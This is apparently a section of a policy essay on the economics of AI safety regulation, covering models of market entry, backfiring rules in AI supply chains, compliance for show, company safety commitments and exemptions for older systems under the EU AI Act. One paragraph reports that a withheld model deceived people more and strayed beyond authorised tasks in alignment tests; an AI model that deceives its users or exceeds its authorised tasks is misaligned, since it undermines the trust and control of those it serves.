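A rule that keeps out entrants does more harm if entrants would have been safer than incumbents. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, give a reason to expect entrants to be less safe. An established company risks its reputation if its model falls short of safety goals, while a new company can more easily avoid such damage. In their mathematical model, the new company can enter the market with much less data than the incumbent has, partly because it can be less safe.

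The result depends on scandals hurting large companies more than small ones. This is plausible for chatbots, since journalists test the famous ones first. It is less plausible for a start-up that sells hiring software to banks, because a bank may ask every supplier for the same documents and has more reason to doubt a company it has never heard of.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) supports the worry about firms that are behind. In the experiment, 338 people played a simple race in pairs. Each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and immediately earned them more. Each unsafe choice added to the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds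 and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

In the two fullest versions of the analysis, players' odds of choosing unsafe development were 80% to 90% higher if their opponent had just chosen it. Players were also more likely to choose it when they were behind than when they were ahead, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two versions. The researchers had not set out to test either effect. They had preregistered the hypotheses that a higher maximum risk and a dislike of risk would each make people choose safety, and the results supported neither. The players were members of the public playing for small stakes, so their choices are only a rough guide to how a company's board would act.

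If the pattern does carry over to companies, it is an argument against exempting older products. An exemption gives the incumbent a cost advantage and so leaves the entrant further behind, and players who were behind took more risks. The incumbent has less to fear from competition, but it also doesn't have to meet the rule.

### How a weak rule on one firm can lower safety

Most AI products pass through at least two companies, and a rule may bind one and spare the other. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how that can go wrong. Their model has a regulator, a generalist that builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as medicine. The moves come in this order:

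1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model and brings it to some level of safety.
4. The specialist raises the safety further, or leaves it, and sells the product.

If either company walks away, both earn nothing. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, because customers pay for safety. Each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. The next table shows the results if the companies split revenue equally.

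| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the generalist does 0.25 units of safety work, because doing none would make the final product worse and reduce the generalist's revenue. If a rule sets a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist, the generalist can do nothing, because the specialist has to meet the minimum and still makes a tiny profit. The generalist saves its whole cost and loses only 0.005 in revenue. The product ends up slightly less safe than with no rule, and the specialist loses nearly all its profit.

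With an equal revenue split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires in this way, and lower minimums within that range reduce safety more. A minimum of 0.38 makes the final product 24% less safe. Below 0.375, the generalist prefers to ignore the rule and carry on as before. Above 0.5, a rule cannot backfire because it requires more safety than the market was already providing. The range of harmful rules widens as the generalist's share of the revenue grows, so a dominant model developer makes the problem worse.

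The last row of the table shows why companies might ask for regulation. Both would earn more if each did half a unit of safety work, but without a rule the specialist would do better to stop early once the generalist had done its part. A law prevents this by requiring both to do their half. This is a more innocent reason for a company to support AI laws than wanting to burden a rival.

The EU AI Act resembles the risky case because it puts most of the duties for a hiring tool on the start-up that builds it and few on the developer of the model inside. The result also depends on the doubtful assumption that the generalist earns nothing extra by making the specialist's work easier.

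*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) found no backfiring in a model with one provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simple cost formula and to the lack of competition between specialists in their model. The timing of the deal also seems to matter. Tsoy's provider does its safety training before it negotiates the fee, so it can charge for the work it has saved the customer. In the 0.49 example, if the generalist did half of the work, its cost would be 0.06 and the specialist would save 0.18. The generalist would do the work if it could collect even half of that saving.

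Real developers fall between the two models. They mostly sell access at a published price that is the same for a regulated bank as for a games company, which resembles Laufer's fixed split. But they also sell the same AI model to thousands of customers, most of them in lightly regulated uses, and would lose business there if they neglected safety. In one example with several specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that a safety minimum applied only to specialists lowered safety in two of three fields. Nobody has reported a developer cutting its safety work because its customers had new duties, and in Europe the high-risk duties have not begun.

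In Tsoy's model, competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others. But competition also shrinks each firm's profit, so each invests less as rivals join, while the provider invests more as it gains customers, since one round of training serves them all. An extra entrant can therefore lower total safety work when there are few firms, but raises it when there are many. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, and because it assumes identical firms, it cannot show what happens when one is exempt.

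### Compliance for show

Safety rules may also produce paperwork without making AI systems much safer. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that sells an AI system to a customer. The vendor chooses how open to be to inspection and how much to do to prevent harm. The customer sees both choices but decides whether to buy based only on openness, which must meet a visible standard, such as having the right documents. After buying, the customer decides how closely to watch the system. Regulators can fine the vendor only if evidence of harm comes out.

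The vendor does no more than meet the visible standard, since more openness would only produce more evidence against it. It prevents more harm when it is more likely to be caught. Customers who would find it expensive to switch suppliers gain little from discovering a problem, so they monitor the vendor less closely, and it then does less to prevent harm.

In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing, and 37% if customers are heavily locked in and there is no independent inspection. Making it easier for customers to switch lowers the chance to 27%, and adding a strong independent auditor lowers it to zero. The numbers are illustrative, but the ranking has some support. Burnat and Davidson cite research that found outsiders cannot test safety claims properly if they can only send questions to a model and read the answers.

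We can extend the model to an exempt vendor by setting the fines to zero. The vendor then prevents nothing, and the chance of harm stays at 60%. This result assumes that a safer vendor sells no more than an unsafe one that has the right documents. Laufer and colleagues assume instead that revenue rises with safety, as does Tsoy in a different form. The effect of an exemption on safety therefore depends heavily on whether safety raises a vendor's revenue.

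### Do business customers pay for safety?

No one has measured what business customers will pay for a safer AI system, but there is some indirect evidence. Very few New York employers published the bias audits that the city requires for some hiring tools. Some employers may not have used such tools, but if many had valued audited products, vendors would have advertised audits and more audits would have been published. Investment in European privacy and security start-ups rose after the GDPR, which suggests that firms will pay for help with legal duties. But some websites dropped small suppliers at the time, without any sign that those suppliers were less careful.

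Buyers often cannot tell which product is safer. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, mention DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and, according to the US Federal Trade Commission, falsely claimed that it could replace a human lawyer. In their model of a developer and two competing firms, policies that strengthen competition on quality always benefit consumers. Policies that strengthen competition on price sometimes do not, because lower prices give firms less reason to improve their products. Qian and colleagues study quality in general and do not discuss safety, but their findings probably also apply to safety where buyers can observe it, for example through a standard test.

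A compliant entrant's prospects against an exempt incumbent depend on whether buyers think the added safety is worth the higher price. Suppose an employer can choose between two hiring tools, and the compliant one costs 500 euros more a year. The employer thinks it has a 1% chance each year of a discrimination claim that would cost 80,000 euros, and believes the compliant tool would halve that chance. The added safety is then worth 400 euros a year, so the employer buys the exempt tool. If the employer puts the chance of a claim at 2%, the added safety is worth 800 euros, and it buys the compliant one. Discrimination law can therefore support competition on safety even where the AI Act exempts a product, if claims are common enough and employers believe the compliant tool's test results.

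### Do developers do more than the law requires?

The largest developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to, and it is unclear whether they have since settled on the legal minimum. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, mostly copied what the leading companies already did, so a framework that matches the law is poor evidence that the law changed it. Nobody appears to have compared the frameworks from before and after that date.

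The law may also discourage ambitious promises. A large developer in California must follow the framework it publishes, and the state can fine it if it doesn't, so promising less lowers its risk of a fine.

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that goes further than the law. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. But the accord has no penalties, and Gan notes that it leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes. In Gan's model, making every laboratory use 25% of its computing for safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, partly because the laboratories respond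 by racing harder.

Companies have a mixed record of keeping earlier promises. In a 2025 study that Burnat and Davidson cite, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their commitments to the White House. OpenAI scored 83%, and the average was about 50%. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That clause is direct evidence that a rival's carelessness can lower a company's own standards, as the race models predict.

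Still, developers sometimes hold models back. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and wrote that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

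No American state forbids a company from releasing a dangerous model, so the decision went beyond any specific legal duty, although OpenAI may have been bound by its own published framework. The company lost some weeks in a market where its rivals were also releasing new models. Its motive is harder to judge, because a business that hands its accounts to an AI agent does not want one that deceives it or exceeds its instructions, so the safer product was also the better one to sell. The case is less informative about dangers that customers would not notice, such as a model that could help someone make a weapon.

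It is also an example of a company acting alone, which Gan's model suggests has limited effect. In the model, if one of three laboratories slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is only about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve.

### What exempting old systems does to safety

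An exemption for older systems could affect safety by delaying their replacement, removing the pressure to add safeguards, and giving them a cost advantage over safer rivals. Only delayed replacement is well documented in any industry, and none of these effects has yet appeared in AI.

Economists have found that American power plants replaced exempt boilers less often. Whether exemptions also delay replacement in AI depends on the product. General-purpose models have short lives, which leaves them little time to benefit from an exemption. GPT-4o, one of the older models that have until August 2027 to meet the EU's duties, entered ChatGPT in May 2024. OpenAI removed it when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, restored it within days because users protested, and retired it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Copies of open-weight models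 last much longer, but developers do not decide how long people keep using them.

Delay in replacing older systems is more likely in software for hiring or credit. SCHUFA has long used logistic regression for its credit scores, which shows that a scoring method can stay in service for many years, but this was before the AI Act, so the Act did not cause it. Firms now have an incentive to leave a design unchanged so that it stays exempt. This makes delay a reasonable prediction, but nobody can observe it before the duties begin in December 2027.

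GPT-4o's history also suggests that an exempt product can still face pressure to become safer. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The next month, because of the lawsuit and bad publicity, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to newer models that it considered safer, though no AI law required it to. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects applicants rarely attracts lawsuits or publicity, because applicants seldom learn that software rejected them, let alone why. The exemption also removes the duty to tell them that the employer used the tool. It therefore probably weakens the pressure on obscure business software but only slightly weakens it on famous chatbots, though this too is a prediction.

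The cost advantage is the most certain of the three because it follows from the law itself. How many sales it will shift is uncertain, since buyers may prefer the tested product. Evidence from the GDPR suggests that costs imposed on new products can prevent many from launching, which would leave fewer entrants to compete on safety.

After 2027, researchers will be able to test these predictions by comparing tools that went on sale just before the cut-off with tools that went on sale just after it, much as Bialek and colleagues compared exempt and regulated boilers. The earlier, exempt tools will be hard to find because the EU database will not list them, and the Act does not require their providers to report problems.
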